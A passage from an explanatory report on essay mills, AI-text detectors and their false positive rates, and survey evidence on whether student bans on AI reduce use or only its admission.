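Evidence on supply is also thin. The English MP Chris Skidmore counted 932 essay mills in the UK when he proposed a ban, up from 881 in October 2020, according to Study International. Repeating the count after June 2022 would have been a simple check on the law. In January 2023 Nick Hillman, director of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, said that official bodies had perhaps not monitored the law's success as they might after other changes in the law (The PIE News, *Essay mills targeting international students in the UK*,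 2023).

England tried to cut off essay mills' advertising. In spring 2022 a minister wrote to internet companies, and Education Hub's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022) published the letter. Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, also issued a notice, *Running down those mills*. But the QAA had been pressing Google, YouTube and Facebook to drop such adverts since 2018, and had persuaded PayPal to plan to remove essay mills from its service, so some of the pressure on sellers came before the offence existed.

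It is almost impossible to isolate what the English law achieved because, as Carrigan points out in *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?*, the ban came only months before ChatGPT. If fewer English students bought essays in 2023, the law might have deterred the sellers, or the students might have switched to ChatGPT because it was cheaper.

### Where the sellers went

Sellers have not disappeared. Amigud and Dawson studied part of the market and found contractors openly offering their services both to and from places where the law prohibits them. Austria outlawed ghostwriting for university students in 2021, but the same agencies still appeared in Austrian search results in 2023. The law did lead some of them to refuse customers with Austrian email addresses, though a student can get round this by opening a new email account.

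Six months after the English ban took effect, The PIE News found Twitter accounts offering essays to international students in Britain. One listed a contact on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and also advertised people to sit students' exams. Thomas Lancaster, an academic integrity specialist at Imperial College London, told the outlet that many mills operate from outside England, where the law would be very difficult to enforce.

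Some of the evidence that the ban failed is weaker than it looks. Cardiff Journalism's *Essay mills preying on vulnerable students three years after ban* opens with a student who, shortly before starting a master's degree in Cardiff, received an Instagram message promising top-grade essays. Cardiff is in Wales, and the English offences cover only students at English institutions, so a seller who offered to write her coursework there would not have broken that law.

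Draper and colleagues found that mills often present their work as tutorial support, and that some run several websites as fronts for one business, with smiling nurses on one and graduating lawyers on another. *On his first day at Sydney Uni, Aaron joined a group chat* (Powers, October 2026) describes people who stopped a new student at the University of Sydney and invited him to scan the QR codes on their badges. The code led him to a WeChat group with more than 400 members, where some of the "classmates" later wiped their selfies and began selling tutoring, leaked exam papers for A$200 to A$300, and spy cameras.

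The cameras film an exam paper so that someone outside can read the answers into the student's earpiece. The university confirmed in June 2026 that material from ten subjects had leaked. SBS News' *A tiny camera. A hidden earpiece* (2026) reported in September that exam cheating was becoming harder to detect and more profitable for sellers of the tools. The law against selling essays probably had little to do with this change. Dawson told Times Higher Education that universities now rely less on unsupervised coursework to establish what students know. That shift gives sellers a reason to target exams.

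### Blackmail

Buying an essay in secret gives the seller power over the student. Draper and colleagues report that mills may ask customers for their university, student number and photo identification, though a writer needs none of these to produce an essay. A seller can then threaten to report a student who cancels an order or stops buying. Underpaid writers can do the same if they work out who the customer is. Some of the threats the researchers found were against students who had never bought anything, or who had bought an essay and decided not to submit it.

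Students who buy from essay mills usually have consumer rights, including a right to withdraw from the contract. But to use those rights, or to go to the university for help, a student has to admit that she approached a mill. Harsher university penalties make the mill's threat to report her more frightening, so she will pay more for its silence. If she has second thoughts, she may even decide that handing in the bought essay is safer than cancelling the order.

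Blackmail could in principle deter buyers, as an extra penalty that falls only on people who break the rule, but only if students know about it. Draper and colleagues note that most appear not to. When researchers in Australia described the risk to students who were considering hypothetical assignments, the number willing to cheat fell by half, though seven would still have bought an essay. One student compared A$1,500 to repeat a failed unit with A$150 for the essay and "a small chance of being caught". The experiment measured only what students said they would do, but it suggests that warning them about blackmail could be a cheaper deterrent than tougher penalties, and one that protects students instead of trapping them. Draper and colleagues want universities to go further and support students who come forward.

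### What chatbots did to the trade

Chegg lost most of its customers after ChatGPT arrived. The judge in its case noted that since 2022 its subscribers had fallen from about 8.1 million to 2.9 million and its worldwide revenue from $729 million to about $330 million. Its share price reportedly fell 97%. Dawson told Times Higher Education that generative AI had replaced homework-help sites as the major threat to academic integrity.

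Chegg's revenue fell by about 55% worldwide and by about three-quarters in Australia. The steeper Australian fall could be partly due to TEQSA, which warned universities about Chegg and took it to court in October 2024. Changes in how Australian universities assess students could equally explain it. It is impossible to tell from one company's accounts, but most of the decline clearly happened where no regulator was suing.

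Other sellers started using AI themselves. In October 2023 Gaumann and Veale looked through search results and the archives of adverts that EU law requires large platforms to keep, and found a wide range of services. EssayAid, which claimed to be registered in the UK and advertised on TikTok, promised an essay within 24 hours "with the power of AI". Gaumann and Veale thought it was probably breaking the English law on both selling and advertising. Times Higher Education's *AI writing services proliferating despite essay mill bans* reports that some services offer to rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it. Mills may also sell AI text as human work, charging customers for something they could have produced themselves in a few minutes.

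Universities' disciplinary records show a similar shift. Proven cases of AI cheating in the UK rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, while cases of traditional plagiarism fell markedly, according to The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025). Some students have probably switched from copying to using chatbots. Because copying is much easier to prove than AI use, the actual shift to AI is likely to be larger than the shift in proven cases.

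Gaumann and Veale argue that several laws against essay mills are so broad that they could apply to ChatGPT, even if the company behind it did not know or intend that students would use it to cheat. They consider prosecutions highly unlikely.

### Essay mills and AI compared

The low rate of essay buying in most surveys is a poor guide to how many students will obey a ban on AI. Buying an essay costs money, takes planning and means trusting a stranger. These obstacles may have deterred more students than any rule did. In one Nigerian survey that Newton includes, 8.2% of students had bought work from a mill. The researcher considered this low and attributed it partly to mills requiring a credit card, which few Nigerians used. A chatbot removes nearly all of these obstacles, so students who never considered an essay mill may well use a chatbot.

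The laws against mills also relied on there being a seller to pursue. A mill has to advertise, take payments and keep a website running, which gave the Australian authorities a way to block sites and win the Chegg case. A ban on AI in coursework has no comparable seller to pursue, because the company that supplies the chatbot also supplies it for many permitted uses. The company may hold records of what a student asked, but a university cannot normally see them. Gaumann and Veale note that students can also run some models on their own computers, where no company has a record.

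Essay mills show that an activity can continue openly despite a ban with criminal penalties when few people expect any consequences. This probably applies to AI too, but the scale may differ, because a student who secretly uses a chatbot has no writer who knows her name and no seller who can threaten her. In the payoff model, hiding is less risky for her than it was for an essay mill's customer.

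## How often do AI detectors accuse the innocent?

Text-matching software is as little use against chatbot essays as against bought ones, so AI detectors look for signs of AI in the writing itself. In 2023, popular detectors wrongly flagged more than half of one set of human essays. The best detectors now flag well under 1% of the text that people write unaided. They do worse on human writing that a chatbot has polished. Most recent tests leave out the detector that many universities pay for.

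### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works by estimating how likely each possible next word is. Given a student's essay, it can therefore put a probability on every word she chose. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, describe how to turn these probabilities into one number, the text's perplexity:

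perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(word *i* | the words before it) )

Here *N* is the number of words. If the model gives every word a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every word a one-in-fifty chance, it is 50. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text usually scores low, and a simple detector flags any text below a cut-off. Some people also write predictably, so it will flag their text too.

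Other detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell them apart. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way. Its developers generate AI texts that closely match human ones, so that the network cannot rely on differences in topic, and they keep retraining it on the hardest cases. The makers of GPTZero, its best-known rival, do not publish the details of their system. Some outside researchers call it a neural classifier, while Epoch AI, a research group, describes it as relying on how predictable a text is and how much that predictability varies through the text.

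Someone has to choose the score at which a detector flags a text. A higher cut-off protects innocent writers but lets more AI text through. Teachers also have to know what the score measures. Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and the University of Georgia's *Academic Honesty and Generative AI* explains that the tool reports either 0% or at least 20%. Other tools give the probability that a writer used AI. NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025) describes a pupil at a Maryland high school who lost marks after a detector put that probability at 30.76%. She says she wrote the piece herself, which the score, taken at face value, made more likely than not.

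### The 2023 findings

The best-known evidence against detectors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 human-written essays from a Chinese forum for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

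To find out why, the researchers asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary, and the average false positive rate fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. These results suggest that the detectors were reacting mainly to plain, predictable wording.

All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below three. A student wrongly flagged by one detector therefore cannot count on a second to clear her, and a teacher should not treat two flags as independent evidence.

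Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small, and most of the detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Al Ali and colleagues later repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in any of the three types of detector they tried. The non-native writers' text was less predictable than the native writers', because of its grammatical errors. Czech has more complex word endings than English, so this does not overturn the English result.

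*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides better evidence for English. It examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy and found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than American ones.

### How much detectors have improved

False positive rates still vary enormously among free detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before people had ChatGPT, the rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The four detectors that relied on the simplest word statistics flagged nearly everything.

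Park and colleagues then ran the same detectors on the versions that the company's human editors had corrected. One detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, and another's fell from 17% to 8%. A student who pays a professional to correct her English could therefore look more or less suspicious, depending on the detector.

The leading commercial tools do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only tool they tried that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without missing more AI text. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of which were fiction. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true false-positive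 rate of up to about 0.6%, and established authors may not write much like students.

Isley and colleagues tested detectors on a more realistic sample, essays that real applicants submitted before ChatGPT was available. GPTZero wrongly labelled between 0.1% and 0.3% of these essays as AI-written, depending on the year, and Pangram at most 0.1%. But each applicant submitted five essays, so an applicant's chance of at least one wrong flag was higher. In the 2022 round, GPTZero flagged 0.3% of essays but 1.4% of applicants.

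These low rates include only the tools' firmest verdicts. Both tools can also label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. If the university had treated that label as a breach, Pangram would have wrongly flagged 11.9% of the 2022 applicants instead of 0.5%.

### When AI polishes human writing

Many rules allow some AI help. For example, some scientific journals and conferences let peer reviewers (the researchers who assess a paper before publication) use AI to improve the wording of a review but not to write it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can tell AI-polished reviews from AI-written ones. They presented the study, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

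The researchers started with 3,499 reviews from conferences held between 2013 and 2017, which no chatbot could have written. They then had several language models produce new reviews of the same papers. The models wrote some from scratch, expanded others from the main points of a human review, and polished human reviews under instructions to preserve their content. The researchers also ran 2,000 reviews through software that disguises AI text. They tested Pangram, GPTZero and three free detectors on the full set of 50,156 reviews.

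| Who wrote the review | Pangram labelled it "AI" | GPTZero labelled it "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 0% | 1% |
| A person, with AI polishing | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| AI, expanding a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| AI alone | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The free detectors did worse. The best of them caught only about 70% of the fully AI-written reviews in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts. It also labelled 4.6% of the polished reviews as AI.

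The second row is the problem for a rule that allows AI only for polishing, because those reviewers did nothing wrong. Saha and colleagues note that NeurIPS, another large AI conference, received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used AI only to polish their text, a 3% false positive rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. The risk also depended on which model did the polishing. Pangram gave the label "AI" to 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, but to 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, a Chinese model. For GPTZero the figures were 1.3% and 9.2%.

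Saha and colleagues tried to build a better detector by training a classifier on their own reviews. It caught nearly all the AI-written reviews and mislabelled only 1.4% of the polished ones, but it mislabelled up to 11.5% when tested on text from a model that was not in its training data. Because a conference cannot know in advance which models its reviewers will use, the researchers conclude that polishing-only rules are not currently enforceable.

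That conclusion holds if a flag leads straight to punishment, but a 3% error rate might be tolerable if a flag leads only to a request for the reviewer's first draft.

The error rate can be far higher than 3%. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but after the rewriting Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Karr and colleagues call this light editing, but they asked the model to improve the prose and make at least some changes, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. Saha and colleagues told their models to keep the content and threw out any review that had grown by more than a quarter. Part of the gap between 3% and 64% is probably due to how much of the original wording the models replaced. A writer who asks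 a chatbot to "improve" a paragraph may not notice how much it has changed.

A total ban is easier to check, because the detector only has to detect whether AI was used on the text at all. A conference with such a ban can act on "mixed" verdicts as well as "AI" ones, and Pangram gave neither label to any of the purely human reviews. Acting on both also catches more disguised AI text. After the researchers disguised the AI-written reviews, Pangram labelled only 45% of them "AI" but another 48% "mixed".

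Even so, detectors enforcing a total ban would miss a lot of light AI use. Pangram classified 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, and GPTZero classified 10.5% as human. Saha and colleagues also expect a ban that relies on detectors to catch careless users and push determined rule-breakers to hide their AI use better. Conferences usually punish people only when they have stronger evidence, such as references to papers that do not exist.

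### How many flagged essays are innocent?

A misconduct panel needs to know the chance that a flagged essay is innocent, which depends on the base rate as well as on the false positive rate. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of rule-breaking essays that the detector flags, and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *d* × *p*]

The table shows a hypothetical case of 1,000 essays written under a ban on AI, with a detector that catches 90% of the AI-written ones. It uses false positive rates of 1%, which Turnitin claimed when it launched its detector, and 4%, which Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai.

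| AI-written essays | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Innocent essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 1% | 45 | about 10 | 17% |
| 50 (5%) | 4% | 45 | 38 | 46% |
| 400 (40%) | 1% | 360 | 6 | 2% |
| 400 (40%) | 4% | 360 | 24 | 6% |

The same detector can be nearly useless as evidence in one class and quite strong in another, depending on how common AI use is. A high rate of use is plausible. In Isley and colleagues' data, GPTZero labelled 29% of the essays submitted in 2025 as AI-written, although the programme forbade AI.

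Concealment makes a flag less trustworthy. Suppose the 50 students in the first row learn to disguise their AI text, and the detector's catch rate drops from 90% to 20%. It now flags 10 guilty students and still flags about 10 innocent ones, so about half of the flags are wrong.

An honest student's risk of being wrongly flagged builds up over a degree. If she submits 40 essays and each has an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, she has a 33% chance of at least one. At 0.2% per essay, the chance is about 8%. But the errors may not be independent. Saha and colleagues warn that a writer's personal style could cause repeated mistakes, in which case most students would never be wrongly flagged and a few would be flagged again and again.

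### How universities and detector makers responded

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, four months after its launch. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, according to its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). At Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of 1%, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin had given it less than a day's notice of the feature and had not explained how it worked. It was also concerned about students' privacy and evidence of bias against non-native writers.

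Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, a memo to instructors from the vice provost, Bill Davis (2026), estimates how many wrong flags a 1% error rate would produce. Turnitin had checked 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024, so the estimate is about 1,485. The 1% rate is an assumption, as nobody counted actual mistakes, and the calculation treats every assessment as human-written. If students had used AI for 30% of them, the same rate would give about 1,040 wrong flags.

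Davis's other figure comes from actual cases. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that went to the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because instructors had submitted only a detector's result. Some of those students may well have used AI. But the university already prohibited relying on a detector alone, which means many instructors were also breaking a rule.

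Some staff complained that the cancellation came without warning in the middle of a semester, according to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Some had treated the detector's results only as a reason to look more closely, for instance by comparing a submission with a student's earlier writing. They thought the university was removing a useful tool because of misuse it had already forbidden. They also asked to see the data behind the memo's statement that false accusations were causing students growing distress and anger.

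Most universities seem to have kept Turnitin. The company licensed its software to more than 16,000 institutions in 2025 (Undark, 2025), although a licence does not mean that teachers use the AI detector. Turnitin has acknowledged a higher error rate of 4% for individual sentences. It declined to let Bloomberg test its service for *Do AI Detectors Work?*, an investigation into students whom detectors had wrongly accused.

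Other makers say the critics are out of date. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* argues that detection had improved greatly by 2025 and cites Jabarian and Imas in support. The company reports a false positive rate of about one in 10,000 on fully human text. Independent tests broadly support Pangram on text that people write without help, but they do not answer the objection about polished text. A university also cannot learn much about Turnitin from these tests, because Epoch AI, Saha and colleagues, and Isley and colleagues all left it out.

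Teachers also still suspect people after giving up detectors. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI than human, GPTZero had not labelled about a third as AI-written. If GPTZero's labels were right, the officers' suspicions were far less reliable than the software.

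The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for quality and whether AI had written them. The programme had never screened applications with a detector or accused anyone. An innocent applicant whose essay sounded like a chatbot could lose marks without learning why or having a chance to reply.

### What wrongful flags do to honest people

Honest students who fear a false accusation may change how they write. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores, so a student might decide to write more simply. That would have backfired with the detectors of 2023, because simplifying the American essays made them far more likely to be flagged. A student usually can't know which kind of detector her university uses. At Washington State, only instructors could see Turnitin's result,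 so students had no warning that an essay might lead to an accusation.

Keeping proof of drafting is safer, and Karr and colleagues, like the OIA, want universities to weigh such proof alongside any detector flag. But this makes honest students save evidence that they did not use AI. It also favours those who type in software that records every change over those who plan on paper and write quickly. And a student who did use AI can produce false drafts with some effort.

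Some honest writers may also try software that disguises AI text, and this can backfire. Saha and colleagues simulated a cautious reviewer who polishes a review with AI, as the rules allow, and then disguises it to avoid a false accusation. GPTZero labelled 3% of these reviews as AI before the disguise and 66% afterwards, while Pangram's rate barely changed. But when Karr and colleagues disguised both polished and fully AI-written abstracts, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4%. The studies used different texts, settings and ways of counting, so a writer cannot predict which result she would get.

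None of these studies tracked how many students respond in any of these ways. The incentive is clearer, because false positives make obeying the rule less attractive in the payoff model. At the error rates Isley and colleagues measured on unaided essays, this effect is tiny. It could be much larger for a non-native speaker who uses a chatbot to correct her English where the rules allow it, or for any student who believes detectors are as bad as they were in 2023.

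Publicity about wrongful flags also helps people who did break the rule. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may let reviewers who used AI blame the detector when caught. A panel that knows detectors make mistakes has to take that defence seriously from anyone who offers it.

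## Do students and workers use AI less where it is banned, or only admit it less?

Detectors miss much of the AI use that people try to hide, so researchers studying whether bans work mostly have to ask the people subject to them. In October 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an American education charity, surveyed 3,801 students taking associate or bachelor's degrees. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that 57% used AI for coursework at least weekly. *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (Price, 2026) reports that weekly use was 48% among students whose school discouraged AI and 27% among those whose school prohibited it.

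The same numbers imply a figure for everyone else. If *x* is weekly use among the remaining 47% of students, then

0.11 × 27 + 0.42 × 48 + 0.47 × *x* = 57,

which makes *x* about 72.

| What students said about their school | Share of students | Use AI at least weekly |
|---|---|---|
| It prohibits AI | 11% | 27% |
| It discourages AI | 42% | 48% |
| It encourages AI, freely or with limits (42%), or none of these (5%) | 47% | about 72% |

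A survey taken once cannot establish that bans reduce AI use. A ban might change only what students admit, and the students at schools with bans may have been different to begin with. Taken at face value, the figures mean that prohibition cuts weekly use by more than 60% and still leaves over a quarter of students using AI every week. Gallup seems to read them this way, since Lumina Foundation and Gallup's *Valued but Out of Reach* (2026) states in a summary of the AI findings that schools' positions on AI "influence how often students use it".

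### How many students would have to be lying?

If prohibition changed only what students told Gallup, 72% of students at prohibiting schools would be using AI weekly, and about five in eight of those users would be denying it.

People do lie on that scale about some things. In the list experiment at Thai Nguyen University, Nguyen and Goto estimated that about three in five students who had cheated with ChatGPT denied it when asked directly. But those students were asked whether they had "cheated", while Gallup, which has no power to punish anyone, asked how often students used AI for coursework. Lying probably explains some, but not all, of the 45-point gap.

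When students who rarely or never used AI gave their reasons, 74% called it unethical or a form of cheating, 68% cited rules that discouraged or prohibited it, and only 14% said they did not know how to use the tools. This is the best sign of real compliance in the survey, although some students may have cited rules because doing so reflects well on them.

### Who says that their school bans AI?

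Students who say their school prohibits AI also differ from other students in what they study. Gallup found that students of business, technology and engineering use AI most, and that most students in technology, vocational and business programmes say their school encourages it. Students who report a ban could therefore use AI less even if the rules had no effect.

Differences in what students study could create a large gap in AI use between schools even if bans had no effect. Suppose 80% of technology students and 30% of humanities students use AI weekly whatever the rule. If schools that encourage AI have 80% technology students and 20% humanities students, and schools that ban it have the reverse, weekly use will be 70% at the first group and 40% at the second. The real differences between fields may well be smaller, but we cannot tell how much smaller from published comparisons that do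 not separate the fields.

Gallup also relied on students to describe their school's position, and many are unsure of it. About half said that at least some of their courses lacked clear rules. Students who never use AI may assume that their school forbids it, and daily users may assume that it is allowed. The clearest rules also tend to be the restrictive ones. Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI's growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026) reports that students in the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences, where courses are least likely to encourage AI, are the most likely to say that all their courses have clear policies. Some of the apparent effect of prohibition could therefore come from having a rule that students understand.

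Another weakness is that Gallup did not sample students at random, but recruited them from an online panel whose members had volunteered to take surveys. Panel members may be more at ease with online tools than their classmates, which would inflate the estimates of AI use at every kind of school. This would distort the gap between schools only if the estimates were inflated more at some than at others. Chance is a smaller concern, because the prohibited group contains roughly 420 students, and in a random sample of that size the margin of error on 27% would be about four points.

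### Bans in high schools

The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, reports that 84% of American high school students used generative AI for schoolwork by the end of the school year, and that nearly 40% of high schools banned it outright. These figures allow a rough check that does not depend on comparing one group of students with another. Even if every student at the other 60% of schools used AI, they would account for only 60 of the 84 percentage points. The remaining 24 would have to come from the schools with bans, so at least 24 in every 40 students there, or about three in five, must have used AI.

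That minimum assumes that schools with bans are about as large as the others. If they had half as many students on average, it would fall to 36%. The figure counts students who have used AI even once, so it does not contradict Gallup's 27%, which counts weekly use. It is also self-reported, so any students who hid their use would make the true figure higher, unless others falsely claimed to use AI. Formal bans at two in five schools evidently left many students using AI and fairly willing to tell a pollster.

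Schools can also block AI tools. In another College Board survey, 45% of principals reported at least some restrictions on reaching them through the school's network. A block is easy to enforce in a classroom, but it doesn't stop students from using AI on a phone or a home computer, where most homework gets done. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023, and David Banks, the schools chancellor, reversed the policy that May.

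Comparing schools with and without bans would have the same problem as comparing colleges. Private high schools are more than twice as likely as public ones both to permit AI and to have policies on it, according to the College Board, so the comparison would partly be between private and public schools.

School rules on AI have since spread quickly. Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026) reports that 74% of students in an early 2026 Gallup survey said their school had rules on AI, up from 51% a year earlier. Education Week (2026) reports that the same survey shows young people's adoption of AI levelling off. This is weak evidence that bans reduce use, because 65% of the school students said their school allowed them to use AI, so most of the rules are not bans.

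### Asking students about other students

Students may lie about their own AI use, so researchers can also ask about their classmates' use. Everyone in a representative sample is also someone else's classmate, so the two averages should match. In the Chicago survey by Ling, Kale and Imas, students put AI use at 60% when asked about themselves and 90% when asked about their classmates.

The direction of the gap depends on what people think they ought to say. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas explains that people who felt they should use AI more would exaggerate their own use, reversing the gap. This could plausibly happen in firms whose managers push staff to adopt AI.

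The size of the gap also depends on the exact question. University of Chicago staff say students reported that about 90% of their peers use AI, while The Hechinger Report says 90% of students believed that the average student on campus uses it. If 60 students in 100 use AI, then the typical student does, and every student could correctly answer yes to the second question. Under that wording, the 30-point gap could arise without anyone lying or overestimating.

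Bruce Sacerdote and Mason Parris-Bacon, economists at Dartmouth College, have since repeated the comparison for particular uses of AI. For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (2026), they surveyed Dartmouth students and a separate national sample of 1,003 students at four-year colleges between June and September 2026. The table gives the national results, taken from Whitford's *Students Say They Don't Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (2026).

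| Use of AI | Say they do it | Say their peers do it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% | −3 |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% | 15 |
| Summarising assigned readings | 39% | 60% | 21 |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% | 31 |
| Solving problem sets without trying to understand the answer | 11% | 49% | 38 |
| Pasting AI text into assignments with little editing | 8% | 50% | 42 |

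The gap is larger for more embarrassing uses, and it disappears for asking a chatbot to explain something, which few people would be ashamed of. Shame would produce this pattern. If students simply overestimated how much their classmates use AI for everything, the gap would appear for explanations too.

Gossip could also lead students to overestimate their classmates' cheating. A student who hears that a classmate pasted in a whole essay will remember it, but few would mention that a classmate asked ChatGPT to explain inflation. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon say they cannot rule out that students are reporting the worst behaviour they have seen among many peers. They think unadmitted cheating is "undoubtedly" part of the explanation, and that overestimation may be another part.

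The true figure for pasted text is probably between 8% and 50%, a range too wide to show the effect of any ban. The survey also does not show whether a teacher had banned the uses in the table. In the Dartmouth sample, 92% agreed that AI harms writing, and a student who believes that has a reason to keep quiet about an AI-drafted essay even if her teacher allows it.

### What a list experiment can add

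In a list experiment, each student reports only how many statements on a list apply to her, so the method doesn't rely on guesses about other people. But if all four harmless statements and the one about cheating apply to her, answering "five" reveals that she cheated, so she may say "four" instead. Nguyen and Goto therefore included one harmless statement that most students would accept and one that most would reject. Fewer than 9% of students gave the highest or lowest possible answer, so few of them faced this problem.

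The students also knew the rule, because their schools explained the punishments for cheating, including with AI, at the start of every semester. An estimated 24% had nevertheless cheated with ChatGPT by May 2023, six months after its release. There is no comparison with a similar university that had no ban, so it is unclear how many more would have used ChatGPT this way without one.

The method still leaves room for error because the statement used the word "cheated". A student who used ChatGPT to rewrite a paragraph and considered it harmless could honestly leave it out of her count. The 24% therefore covers AI use that students regard as cheating, which may be less than the use that the university prohibits.

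Researchers could test bans better by running list experiments at universities with and without them, using a neutral statement such as "I used AI for coursework last week". Because list experiments hide individual answers, they need many respondents. At the precision Nguyen and Goto achieved, with about 460 students in each group, two universities would have to differ by about 19 points before researchers could be confident that the difference was real. A study of that size could detect a gap like Gallup's 45 points, but not the effect of a ban that reduces use by a tenth.

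### Hiding AI use that teachers allow

Students hide AI use even when it is allowed, so a gap between what they do and what they admit isn't good evidence against bans. *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 97 college students who used AI chatbots in their academic work. Of these, 52 said they had permission to use AI, 18 said they did not, and most of the rest were unsure. Only nine of the 97 always disclosed their use, so at least 43 of the 52 who said they had permission sometimes did not.

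Among the 88 who did not always disclose their AI use, 54% feared that others would judge them, 44% feared a penalty, 39% wanted an advantage over classmates and 37% felt that they were cheating. Lifting a ban would address the fear of a penalty and perhaps the sense of cheating, but it would do little about the fear of judgment or the wish for an advantage. One student kept his chatbot secret from his friends and avoided using it in group projects because he thought they had not discovered the trick.

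The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through mailing lists and word of mouth, so the percentages are rough. Their interviews with 15 of the students who sometimes hid their use show how the rules matter as well. One student added references to ChatGPT in a course where the instructor had explicitly approved it, but hid his use in courses where he considered the policy a "gray area". Another said that with lenient lecturers she only reorders the chatbot's points. A third made few changes to printed assignments, which she thought were harder to check, but rewrote the AI's answers in her own words for work submitted online.

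These students put more work into hiding their AI use when they expected closer checks, much as Sanchirico's menu of avoidance methods predicts. Several also hid it from classmates, telling only close friends who used chatbots too, and one pointed out that a classmate with a worse mark might report them.

Vague rules can have nearly the same effect as bans. In an opinion article, *What Your Students Aren't Telling You About AI*, Söken (2026) quotes a student who said that nobody wanted to ask "in case the teacher said, no, you can't do that, that's cheating". Asking could have turned a doubtful use into a forbidden one, so students used AI quietly instead. Two survey studies from 2026, *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* and *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*, treat unclear rules and stigma as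 separate influences. The distinction matters because a university can clarify a rule much faster than it can remove a stigma.

People also hide AI use where there is no rule. Some of the people quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) don't mention that AI helped with their emails, and one would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Others were glad to disclose it because they did not want credit for work they hadn't done. Enthusiasm for AI can also lead to concealment. One lecturer would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because they "won't hear anything bad against it".

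### The penalty for admitting it

People who expect others to think less of them for using AI are often right. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University ran four experiments on how people judge colleagues who use AI. Participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who got other help or none. In a simulated hiring task, managers who did not use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who frequently used AI preferred such candidates.

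*The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use than when the user disclosed it. Staying silent is therefore the better choice for users unless they expect to be found out, and they have little reason to expect that if no detector can reliably spot their AI text.

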